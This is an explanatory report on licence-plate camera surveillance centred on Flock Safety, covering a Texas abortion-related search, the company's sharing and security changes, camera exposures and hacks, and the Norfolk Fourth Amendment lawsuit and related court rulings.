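On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas searched Flock for a woman's car. He entered "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason. His first search went back one week and covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks. His second went back a month and covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, according to logs that EFF obtained. Some of the cameras were in Illinois and Washington, where the law protects abortion. RANGE Media's *'Had an abortion, search for female.'* later established that Spokane County's cameras were among them.

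The sheriff, Adam King, described the search as a welfare check. In 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide*, he said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death. Flock repeated this account, insisted that deputies had been looking for a missing person and accused its critics of misleading the public.

Records released later contradict much of this. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus". The woman had taken abortion pills more than two weeks before her partner called the sheriff, so an emergency from blood loss was unlikely by then. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective mentioned no worried relatives and no blood. Deputies collected the partner's photographs and the envelope the pills had come in, and asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge the woman. Prosecutors said Texas law did not allow it.

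About a week after the searches, the woman came to the sheriff's office. Officers interviewed her about the abortion and looked through her text messages before they learned that she had come to report her partner for choking her and putting a gun to her head. Prosecutors later charged him over the alleged assault.

The sergeant's report gives the welfare account some support. He wrote that the partner's call did not make sense and that he feared the man had hurt the woman and her children, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. Colleagues had tried and failed to reach her. However, he wrote the report on June 5, after the search had become national news, and did not explain why he had given the abortion as his reason for the search. Flock points out that the deputies wrote in their reports that she could not be charged.

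The sheriff's claim that the woman was never under investigation is wrong, and the published police reports do not support the story of a frightened family. The sergeant may well have worried about her while his colleagues investigated her abortion. The case became public only because he typed a candid reason for the search. If he had written "welfare check", the log would have looked unremarkable in Illinois and Washington.

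### Flock's changes

Flock has since tightened its sharing rules several times. The earlier dates below come from Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data with ICE?*, the company's notice to Californian agencies, and Denver7's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies among investigation concerns*. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes the latest changes, which the company announced in August 2026.

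| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Californian agencies lose national lookup |
| June 2025 | Agencies outside California can no longer set up sharing with those inside it; filters begin to reject terms such as "abortion", "immigration" and "ICE" |
| July 2025 | The filters extend to California; departments can require case numbers and set their own list of search reasons |
| August 2025 | Flock halts its federal pilots; federal users lose statewide and national lookup but keep one-to-one sharing |
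| By January 1, 2027 | Every search needs a case code, except in emergencies; the audit tool becomes compulsory; departments can limit outside searches by type of offence; default retention falls from 30 days to seven |

Flock also removed Illinois and Virginia from national lookup in 2025. These changes close some gaps. A federal agent can no longer search the whole country from a Flock account, and Flock says it can no longer turn on out-of-state sharing for a Californian department, as it did in Mountain View.

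The filters are much weaker because they block words rather than purposes. Officers soon found they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Flock then offered a drop-down menu of acceptable reasons. Limits by type of offence have the same weakness if the searching officer selects the offence.

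Requiring a case number should deter officers from searching for a former partner, but it will do less to prevent searches for immigration and abortion cases. A deputy who helps ICE may have a genuine case number, and the Texas searches included one. The number shows that a case exists, but not whether the camera's owner would accept the case's purpose.

Shorter retention would limit how far back police can search. According to the ACLU, Flock says about 90% of searches happen within a week of the data's collection. That is hard to reconcile with Langley's claim that a 14-day limit would reduce the number of crimes solved by 30%, unless searches of older reads are far more likely to help solve a crime. The new rules also let police preserve reads connected to a case number. The ACLU fears that this could keep data on many innocent drivers for longer if police can preserve everything a search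 returns, rather than only the evidence.

These search rules do not apply to live alerts. Many Flock customers compare passing plates with the FBI's national hot lists, and one of those lists targets immigrants on behalf of ICE, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). A department that uses that list receives alerts about those drivers without anyone having to type a reason.

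### Federal demand in late 2026

ICE still gets Flock's data by asking local police to run searches. It has cooperation agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), so many of these officers can help lawfully. In *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, Wilkins (2026) reports thousands of such lookups. Flock says it is the only major plate-reader company without a Department of Homeland Security contract, but ICE does not need one if local officers run the searches.

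Federal agencies also have sources of plate data that Flock's settings don't affect. Reason's *How ICE Is Watching Your Thanksgiving Drive* (2025) reports that ICE has demonstrated a phone app that scans a plate and finds earlier sightings nationwide in Motorola's data. The Border Patrol has built its own network of plate readers, according to the ACLU. The FBI wants to spend up to $36 million on nationwide access to a commercial database, according to Slashdot's *FBI Wants to Buy Nationwide Access to License Plate Readers*. In October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas warned the bureau that its plan risked "substantial abuses of Americans' data" (Wu, 2026, *House Democrat presses FBI on license plate readers*).

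Agencies can also get plate reads less visibly through High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas, an anti-drug programme that the White House's drug policy office oversees. The programme copies reads from local Flock, Axon and Motorola cameras to federal databases (Koebler, 2026, *Following 404 Media Investigation, Senator Demands Info*). Other federal, state and local agencies can then search the copies. In Georgia, cities may not run plate readers beside state roads unless they sign an agreement with the programme (Stanley, 2026, *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data*).

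Copying plate reads weakens any safeguard that applies only to the original data. If a city turns off sharing in Flock or deletes its reads after a week, the federal copies presumably remain. The drug policy office commissioned a review of the programme's privacy practices, which the contractor MITRE finished in 2024. The office has not published it. In October, Senator Ron Wyden asked for its release.

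### The case for wide sharing

Police have a strong practical reason to share licence-plate data, because a suspect can leave a small town in minutes and a department with 30 cameras soon loses the car. Rankin and Lauer cite the tracking and arrest of a former North Carolina police officer who, according to the authorities, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury later declined to bring charges, but officers who receive such a threat do not have time to wait for each county along the route to approve a request.

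Urgent cases like this justify some nationwide searches, but not making every search nationwide. The Texas sergeant searched 83,345 cameras, and the sightings he reported were in Dallas, in his own state. Software could search nearby cameras first and require a specific reason before an officer widened the search. Chuck Wexler, head of the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, believes police can balance privacy and crime-fighting, but expects them to do so more through departments' policies than through changes by Flock.

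### When a new purpose becomes misuse

A search is easy to call misuse when a rule forbids it. Washington law covered the user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office who searched for ICE, but how it applied to a Texas sergeant is far less clear. EFF thinks his searches may have broken the law in Washington and Illinois, though Washington had no statute on plate readers at the time.

If no rule forbids it, searching for a new purpose is not in itself misuse. A town that bought cameras to find stolen cars would probably be glad if they helped find a missing child. But people may still object to a search that is legal where the officer works. Kate Bertash of the Digital Defense Fund, who studies plate readers and abortion surveillance, objects that police in one state can now investigate something that is a human right in another.

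A better test is whether somebody with authority over the cameras knew the purpose of the search and had a chance to refuse. The Border Patrol's searches in Renton fail this test even if they were all about drug trafficking, because the police there did not know about them. If a town council has openly agreed to let its police help ICE, searches the police make for ICE on the town's own cameras pass the test, even if some residents dislike the policy. Their searches of another town's cameras pass only if that town has agreed too.

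Flock's new limits by type of offence will let each department record which searches it allows. If a department blocks immigration searches, an officer who labels one as a theft to get around the block will clearly be misusing the system. But a department that never opens the settings will not have made a choice, and its residents may again learn from a newspaper or a university who has been searching their cameras.

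## Exposed cameras and stolen logins

In late 2025 anyone on the internet could watch at least 60 of Flock's cameras without a username or password, according to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*. An audit log would not identify these viewers because it only records people who log in. A reporter confirmed the exposure by waving at one of the cameras at a junction in Bakersfield, California, while watching the live picture on a phone.

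The cameras were Condors, which pan, tilt and zoom to follow people rather than read plates. Outsiders could watch live video, download 30 days of recordings and open control panels to change settings and read log files. They saw children on playground swings and a man crossing a shop's car park. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades, who appeared minutes later on another open feed farther down the path. The picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone.

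Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist, discovered the feeds and examined them with the security researcher Jon Gaines. Jordan said he had used the footage and public sources to identify individuals. In an interview for WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, he gave the example of a woman who walked alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m.

### Flock's account

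Flock Safety blamed a troubleshooting interface that was "temporarily accessible on the internet" in its *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025). It gave no dates, so the length of the exposure is unknown. The 30 days describe how far back the recordings went. Flock told police departments that the cameras had been part of routine testing with mobile-phone carriers, according to an email WPTV obtained.

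Flock said it had corrected the fault promptly and told the affected customers. One was the police department in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where the public could view at least one downtown camera, according to The Gazette. Flock would not tell the Dallas Observer whether any of the others were in North Texas.

Flock says the interface did not allow camera control, but 404 Media says outsiders could change settings, and WPTV says they could delete video. All three accounts could be right if Flock uses "control" to mean steering the camera. Deleting video would be more serious for police, because it could destroy evidence.

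Flock also said the video was comparable to what anyone can see from a public road, and that nothing sensitive was accessible. This is true of any single moment of the footage, but a passer-by can't replay the past month, or watch a playground for hours from another state without anyone noticing.

### Motorola, Uzbekistan and two older cases

Motorola's cameras had leaked plate data in much the same way. In January 2025 the security researcher Matt Brown showed that some were streaming video and vehicle details to the open internet, according to 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool*. Brown found more than 150 misconfigured systems, and one in Nashville recorded nearly 1,000 vehicles in 20 minutes, according to TechNadu. A privacy advocate then wrote a program that copied plates from the feeds into a spreadsheet, to show that a stranger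 could track drivers in real time. The Condor feeds were more intimate, but the plate data was easier to search because a plate number is the same text at every camera.

In December 2025 TechCrunch reported that the security researcher Anurag Sen had found the database of Uzbekistan's national vehicle-tracking system open without a password, with millions of images and videos. According to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan’s National Vehicle Tracking System Exposed Online*, the system has about 100 cameras, which detect offences such as driving through red lights or without a seat belt, and the exposed data included their coordinates. The cameras had been open for four months, according to Qalampir.uz's *Unresolved major problem*.

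The interior ministry rejected the report, according to Kun.uz's *Interior Ministry responds to reports on alleged vulnerabilities in road camera platform* (2025). UzDaily's *Uzbek Ministry of Internal Affairs Denies Reports of Data Leak* says the ministry claimed that the recordings contained no personal data and that the website existed to show citizens their own fines. The first claim is hard to accept, because a recording must identify the car to be useful for issuing a fine. The state's Cybersecurity Center also found no confirmation of a vulnerability, but one of its officials said a "test server" and associated systems "have been secured", according to The Tashkent Times. That could mean staff closed a gap after the complaint or there had never been one.

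Sheffield, in northern England, had a similar failure in 2020. The Register, a technology news site, reported that the control page for the city's plate readers needed no login and gave access to about 8.6 million reads. The council and South Yorkshire Police took the page offline within hours and said that, as far as they knew, nobody had come to harm.

The 2019 breach at Perceptics, an American company that made plate readers for border crossings, had a different cause. Perceptics had copied images of travellers and plates from Customs and Border Protection to its own network without permission. Hackers broke into that network, and some of the images appeared on the dark web. The government's inspector general later counted about 184,000 images of travellers' faces among the stolen files. Customs and Border Protection suspended Perceptics from federal contracts but later lifted the suspension.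 Better security on the agency's own network would not have prevented the theft, because the hackers took the images from the contractor's network.

### Stolen police passwords

An intruder with an officer's password can do much more than one who finds an open camera, because a Flock account can search licence-plate reads from many cities at once. In November 2025, Wyden (2025) and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Flock for not requiring multi-factor authentication, in which users enter a password and then prove their identity another way, such as with a code or a physical key.

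Congressional staff checked a public tool that lists accounts compromised by infostealers, malware that copies passwords from infected computers, and found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Jordan also gave them a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum where someone appeared to be selling Flock accounts. About 75% of Flock's police customers had joined national lookup, so a thief with one of their passwords could have followed a car across much of the country.

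The letter's documented case of unauthorised access involved federal agents. A detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, let members of a drug task force use his login, and a Drug Enforcement Administration officer ran several searches with it. The police department turned on the second login step only after a reporter identified the password sharing. The letter does not show that a criminal or foreign spy ever ran a search.

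Lawmakers also pointed to four companies, including Uber, that the FTC had already pursued over a lack of two-step login. Smalley reports in *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety’s cybersecurity practices* that neither the FTC nor Flock answered a request for comment. In a fact sheet, Flock Safety said that two-step login had been the default since November 2024 and that the vast majority of its police customers used it or a single sign-on service. But customers can turn off two-step login, and those that do so carelessly are left exposed.

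Flock made two-step login compulsory for everyone at the start of August 2026, nine months after the letter, according to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). The letter also criticised second-step codes sent by text message, which a thief can intercept or trick an officer into revealing, and asked for methods that resist such tricks.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose thieves have 35 stolen passwords and the second step blocks each one independently with probability *b*. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − *b*³⁵.

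| Share of stolen passwords blocked | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 3% |

The blocking rates are hypothetical. But when one account can search thousands of networks, a second login step that stops nine thieves in ten is nearly useless against a determined group. Limiting what each account can search would reduce the damage when an account is compromised. Two-step login also does little to prevent deliberate sharing, because a detective who lends a colleague a password can pass on the code too.

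### Tehran's traffic cameras

The most serious reported intrusion into city cameras was military. A US-Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026. Israel had tracked him with the help of Tehran's street cameras, according to an Associated Press investigation citing an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. A senior Israeli defence official gave a similar account in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026).

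The Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before the strike on Khamenei. One camera near his compound showed where his bodyguards and drivers parked, when they arrived and whom they escorted, according to CTech's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*. According to Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, analysts used algorithms to model the guards' routines.

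It is hard to judge how much the cameras contributed. NPR had not confirmed the Financial Times' account of how Israel combined the footage with other data. Officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed street cameras alongside hacked payment platforms and recruited insiders. The sources are mostly anonymous officials, who may prefer talking about hacked cameras to talking about informants.

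Still, the basic claim is plausible, and not only for Israel. Hamas hacked Israeli cameras before its attack of October 7, 2023, Russia has hacked cameras in Ukraine, and Iran has hacked them in Israel, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. A government that fills its capital with cameras to watch its citizens also gives its enemies more cameras to hack. The Associated Press found that Iran had been warned repeatedly that its surveillance systems were compromised.

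### What a movement history gives away

A single leaked image shows that a car was in one place at one time. A month of reads can show where its driver sleeps and works, which clinic or church they visit, and when their house is likely to be empty. Repeated sightings can also be used to predict someone's movements. For example, a stalker with pictures of a woman on a trail on four successive Tuesdays could work out where and when to wait for her.

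Such a history can expose people who never appear in it. The Tehran analysts reportedly watched the guards because the guards' movements revealed those of the man they protected. Someone could similarly learn about a witness in hiding from a relative's journeys.

Removing plates and names does not make the data safe. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied the mobile-phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of them. Plate reads are sparser than phone records, so it might take more of them to single out a driver, but a neighbour or former partner who already knows a few of the driver's journeys could probably find the rest. A leak of this data is harder to remedy than a stolen password, because drivers can't easily change where they live.

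### Shorter retention and its limits

Deleting reads sooner leaves less to steal. If a system keeps reads for *R* days and an intruder copies everything for *U* days before anyone notices, the intruder gets about *R* + *U* days of movements.

| Retention period | Intruder found after one day | Intruder found after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3 days | 122 days |
| 7 days | 8 days | 127 days |
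| 30 days | 31 days | 150 days |
| 5 years, as in Los Angeles | 1,826 days | 1,945 days |

Short retention therefore protects well against a quick theft but poorly against an intruder who stays in the system, as Israel reportedly did for years in Tehran. Detection matters more against a long intrusion, and very long retention is bad in both cases.

Flock's new seven-day retention default will change less than it seems to, because it applies only to new police customers and existing ones keep their current periods, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). The ACLU recommends 48 hours. Langley applies Flock's figure of about 90% of searches within a week only to searches without a full plate, so it may not hold for all searches. Detectives who already know the plate may most need older reads.

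### Keeping data on the camera

Another option is to store reads only on the camera that made them. An intruder would then have to break into cameras one by one instead of stealing a single password. But police could no longer search a whole city at once, and anyone who stole a camera would have its records.

In September 2026 hackers pulled down a Flock camera from above a road and copied nearly all its data, Cox (2026) reported in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*. They recovered 27,321 video clips, each a second or two long, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). The clips total about 8 to 15 hours of video from one road. The figure of 1.6 million images in TechSpot's headline comes from the camera's logs and counts the images it generated over about 21 days, not images the hackers recovered. Much of the most sensitive storage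 stayed encrypted, and the hackers did not get into Flock's central servers.

The clips are still awkward for the company. In a security alert, Flock Safety (2025) had played down the risk from stolen cameras, saying they kept footage only briefly after transmitting it. It also saw no need at the time to repair cameras already in use. The stolen camera's logs contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save images when its storage was full, so the camera may not have been deleting old data as intended. Flock replied that it had too little detail to assess the hackers' claims.

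Each camera could instead check plates against its own copy of the hot list and discard those that don't match. This would leave almost no movement history to steal, but detectives could not look up past sightings, and a thief could take the hot list from a camera. Flock's cameras apparently could not do this now, because Flock seems to read the plates on its servers.

### Independent testing

Outsiders found the Condor, Motorola, Uzbek and Sheffield exposures, which suggests that the operators were not checking their own systems well enough. Flock had the security firm Bishop Fox test its cameras, software and cloud storage between January and March 2026, with access to the source code. Castaldo (2026), Flock's security chief, writes in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that the testers found 36 problems and that by September Flock had fixed 24 of them, as Bishop Fox confirmed, including the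 two rated critical and all seven rated high.

Flock has published only a summary of the report, though customers can download the full version. The summary gives totals of 36 problems and 24 complete fixes, but its breakdown by severity lists 28 problems and 25 complete fixes. Flock decided not to replace its first-generation cameras, which run Android 8.1, an operating system from 2017. It will write security updates for them itself, which can work as long as it keeps paying engineers to do so.

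One of Flock's fixes, meant for stolen cameras, was to add Secure Boot to older models. Each stage of the start-up software now checks the next before running it, so a thief can't start the camera with altered software. Castaldo says this stops thieves from reading stored images. But Secure Boot doesn't encrypt anything, and the hackers in September found that the camera held the key to one of its own encrypted areas.

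A yearly test can also miss a mistake that someone makes the following week. The Condor exposure came from a few cameras set up differently for testing, and frequent automatic scans of a company's own internet addresses are more likely to catch that kind of error. Flock has also started a programme that credits researchers who report flaws. It will have to treat them differently from Jordan, whose claims it called inaccurate. At the time, Langley told a Virginia police chief that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack" from activists.

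## Norfolk, Virginia, and the American rules

Some drivers object to the police having plate reads at all, even if the data is safe from thieves. Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran in Norfolk, Virginia, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker from neighbouring Portsmouth, sued Norfolk in 2024 over its Flock cameras. They argue that a city may not record everybody's movements without a warrant. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city on January 27. Schmidt and Arrington have appealed.

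### What the cameras recorded

Norfolk rents 176 cameras at $2,500 each a year, or about $440,000 in total. They stand in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions, in shopping areas, near motorway ramps and on the main roads into the city. Police can also see reads from 43 cameras owned by others. The residents' appeal brief, *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026), lists the public housing authority, a university and two hardware-store chains among the owners.

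The police kept reads for 30 days until July 2025, when a new state law cut the period to 21. They don't apply that limit to reads an officer has downloaded.

Both sides' experts studied the reads of the two residents' cars from February 19 to early July 2025.

| | Schmidt | Arrington |
|---|---|---|
| Reads by Norfolk's own cameras | 475 | 324 |
| Reads by all Flock cameras in the region | 526 | 849 |
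| Daily average, Norfolk's cameras (city's expert) | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Average distance between reads on the same day | 3.5 miles | 2.5 miles |
| Average time between reads on the same day | 47.5 minutes | 49.5 minutes |

Both cars were among the 5% that Norfolk's cameras read most often, so the system has fewer records of a typical driver. However, the city's expert first discarded about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete, and an officer could still find some of those pictures by the car's appearance.

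Davis ruled that the residents could challenge the collection and storage of their reads, which was happening every day, but not officers' searches of the database, because Norfolk's police had never looked up either car before the lawsuit and seemed unlikely to do so.

### One sighting on a public road

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Under the amendment, police conduct a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. For a search, they normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause.

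The residents concede that a single photograph of a car on a public road does not meet this test. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it. The Supreme Court held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a journey on public roads, since anyone could have watched it. The same reasoning covers one read of Schmidt's plate, which shows only that the car passed a particular junction at a particular time. But the justices left open how they would rule on "dragnet type" practices that watched everybody.

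### Long records of movement

Later rulings protect people from the accumulation of such sightings. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory, because many sightings together can reveal far more than any one of them. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. The Supreme Court decided the case narrowly, holding that attaching the device was a trespass, but five justices thought that long-term tracking could itself violate privacy.

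A majority adopted that view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), about a robbery suspect whose phone companies gave police his location history. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, extended it to planes that had filmed about 90% of Baltimore for some 12 hours a day. People appeared only as blurred dots, but the judges found a likely violation because police could follow a dot to a house and work out who it was.

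| Case | What police obtained | Constitutional search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Knotts*, 1983 | One car journey | No |
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 12,898 phone locations, about 101 a day | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | 45 days of daytime aerial pictures | Yes |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Two hours of a phone's locations | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | 21 days of plate reads, two or three a day for these drivers | No |

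The Norfolk ruling came five months before *Chatrie*, so Davis could not take account of it.

### Whether Norfolk's cameras record enough

In February 2025 Davis had refused to dismiss the lawsuit, writing that the residents alleged facts "notably similar to those in Carpenter", according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents them. After seeing the evidence, he concluded that the cameras could not track "the whole" of anyone's movements. He also considered when plate readers would become too intrusive, and answered "not today" for Norfolk.

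His main reason was that the phone records in *Carpenter* held 30 to 50 times as many locations per day as the plate reads did. Norfolk's cameras cover 75 places in a city of 66 square miles with about 1,700 miles of road, and a car that leaves one of those places goes unrecorded until it reaches another. The reads seldom show where a trip began or ended, or where the driver stopped on the way.

The ratio overstates the difference because a phone on a bedside table keeps producing locations all night, while a plate reader records a car only when it moves. The phone locations in *Carpenter* were also less precise. Each covered between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, whereas a plate read gives the exact junction. However, the phone's night-time locations show where its owner sleeps, which a camera half a mile from the house does not.

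The residents think Davis set the wrong test. In their view, the test should be whether police can work out a person's habits, which requires only part of the person's movements. One of their experts, the mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, used road-planning data to simulate more than 15,000 car trips in Norfolk. About 79% of the trips passed at least one camera. About 55% could be partly reconstructed, because some of the route lay between the first camera and the last.

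Most people repeat a few trips. If a driver has six regular trips, each with an independent 55% chance of being reconstructible, the chance that at least one can be reconstructed is 99.2% (1 − 0.45⁶), and the chance that all six can be is only about 3% (0.55⁶). Higdon-Topaz's fuller model gave 99.4% for at least one trip, 94.4% for at least two and 77.9% for at least three.

Both sides can therefore be right about the numbers, because the police can learn something about almost every regular driver in Norfolk but can learn everything about very few of them. The case depends on whether the Constitution forbids the police from learning even part of what a driver does, or only from learning all of it.

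Another of the residents' experts, the crime analyst Andrew Wheeler, analysed the real reads. He inferred from one pattern when and how often Schmidt went to the supermarket. He could also estimate when Arrington visited her father, and for how long, on a day when cameras read her plate 14 times. Wheeler admitted that these inferences were uncertain, and the city's expert called them speculative. But Norfolk's officers make similar inferences. One testified in a state court that he had used Flock reads to reconstruct a suspect's route and show that it was not the one the man had claimed.

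### Cameras, trips and days

A simple model shows how the answer would change with more cameras. Suppose a driver makes *t* trips a day and passes an average of *λ* camera sites on each trip. A system that keeps reads for *R* days holds about *λtR* reads of the car. If the sites are scattered at random along the routes, a trip passes none of them with probability e^−*λ* and exactly one with probability *λ*e^−*λ*. Higdon-Topaz's figure of 79% corresponds to a *λ* of about 1.56.

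| Camera sites | Trips that pass at least one | Trips that pass at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 54% | 18% |
| As in Norfolk | 79% | 46% |
| Twice as many | 96% | 82% |

The model's 46% is lower than the 55% in the simulation, probably because Norfolk put its cameras where suspects were likely to drive, rather than at random, and tried to leave no easy way around them. Two sightings are enough to establish a route, so the share of trips in the last column matters most. Doubling the number of camera sites would nearly double that share. Norfolk began with a plan for 20 cameras in 2022, and emails in the case show officials asking for more than the 172 they first bought.

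Retention determines which habits are visible. At 3.2 reads a day, Schmidt's record would grow as follows.

| Reads kept for | Reads of Schmidt's car | A weekly visit appears | A monthly visit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 22 | once | perhaps once |
| 21 days | 67 | 3 times | perhaps once |
| 30 days | 96 | 4 times | about once |
| 5 years, as in Los Angeles | 5,800 | 260 times | 60 times |

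These counts assume that the route passes a working camera every time. Virginia's cut in retention from 30 days to 21 removed almost a third of the reads, but visits to a church on three successive Sundays still look like a habit. With seven days of retention, a weekly visit looks the same as a single one, although a daily commute is still obvious.

### The city's best reply

The residents' test would require a warrant for most ordinary detective work, because any tool that helped to reveal a habit would count as a constitutional search. Police may lawfully put a security camera outside a church, where it records everyone who attends each week. They may also follow a suspect's car, interview neighbours and ask for doorbell video. Davis rejected the residents' argument partly because their test would cover so much. He reasoned that when police have to do a lot of other work to fill the gaps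 between reads, that work reveals the driver's life and the cameras contribute only a few pieces of information.

The law also requires drivers to display a plate so that others can identify the car, so it is odd to call the plate private. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) similarly describes plate reads as "discrete, point-in-time observations" at fixed places. Before Davis ruled, nearly every court to consider the question had held that police may search plate databases without a warrant.

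The reply is weaker on the cost of surveillance. Following one car for three weeks takes a team of officers, so in the past police did it only to people they had reason to suspect. Norfolk's cameras made about 41 million vehicle detections in 29 days in the spring of 2025, almost all of drivers under no suspicion, and an officer can later look up any of them. The Supreme Court gave weight to both points in *Carpenter*, and the residents complain that Davis passed over them. Mark Talbot, the police chief at the time of the lawsuit, also described the network's reach differently in 2023, when he told the city council that it would be difficult to drive any distance without "running into a camera somewhere".

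### The appeal and the courts that disagree

The residents filed their brief with the Fourth Circuit on April 13, 2026. They have support from groups that rarely agree, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) and the libertarian Cato Institute in a separate brief (2026). The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* argues that judges should consider the wider surveillance system that the cameras feed. That would help Arrington in particular, since most of the reads of her car came from other owners' cameras. In late November, news coverage still described the case as on appeal.

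On June 29 the Supreme Court strengthened the residents' position in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit-union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to get phone locations from Google. The justices held, six to three, that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. They did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which also has the residents' case.

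*Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that a record is too short to matter, but it does not settle the Norfolk case. A phone goes with its owner into homes and clinics. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the justices also reasoned that people do not meaningfully choose to expose a phone's location. A car on a public road, by contrast, is visible to everyone. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* therefore treats plate readers as an open question.

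Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that two trial judges have since ruled in opposite ways on plate-reader evidence. In Oklahoma in October, Judge Sara Hill threw out evidence from a deputy's search of a car's history. The deputy had no apparent reason for the search except the car's Californian plate, and the search returned a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill called the practice "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and refused to exclude plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis wrote that the cameras provide only a "snapshot" of a car's location.

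Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, about half the rate at which Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt. A denser network therefore doesn't explain why Hill and Davis disagreed. Hill's case involved an actual search, made for a bad reason, with a result that crossed state lines, while nobody had looked up the two people in Davis's case. That difference suggests that drivers whose plates police have searched may have a better chance in court than drivers who object to the cameras in general.

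Flock expects higher courts to overturn Hill's ruling. An appeals court in Chicago was due to consider Illinois's plate readers in September (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license*). NCLA, a civil-liberties law group, has a similar case against Marco Island, Florida, before the appeals court whose decisions bind Alabama. If these courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take up plate readers.

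### What state rules require

Davis treated Virginia's law as some evidence of how much surveillance the public accepts, but said that legislators cannot set the constitutional limit. States differ greatly in how much surveillance they allow.

| State | Retention | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 34, 2015) | No general limit; each agency sets its own | Each agency publishes its permitted purposes; no sharing outside California's public agencies, on the state attorney general's reading; a record of every search; people harmed by a breach can sue for at least $2,500 |
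| Virginia (in force July 2025) | 21 days, longer for evidence in a case | Use only for suspected crimes, missing or endangered people, human trafficking and certain alerts; sharing only with police in Virginia; audits; deliberate misuse is a crime |
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes, unless the read leads to an arrest or a similar result | Police may not store or pass on ordinary reads |
| Missouri (executive order, September 2026) | 30 days | Monthly audits |
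| Wyoming (proposal) | 3 minutes | Not yet law |

California's law relies more on openness than on limits. It lets Los Angeles keep plate reads for five years if the police publish a policy. Victims of misuse can sue, but unlike Virginia's law, it has no criminal penalty, which is why the San Jose officer was not charged. Missouri's 30-day limit matches the period Flock has used by default, so it changes little for a department that never altered the setting. It was also set by a governor's order, which is easier to withdraw than a statute.

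Unlike longer limits, New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping plate records allows enough time to send an alert but leaves no history to search or steal. Such a rule would end the dispute in Norfolk, because police could not use the records to trace where someone goes to church.

It would also end searches of stored reads, which seem to provide most of the benefit that cities like Oakland get. It would not prevent wrongful stops, because those begin with alerts.

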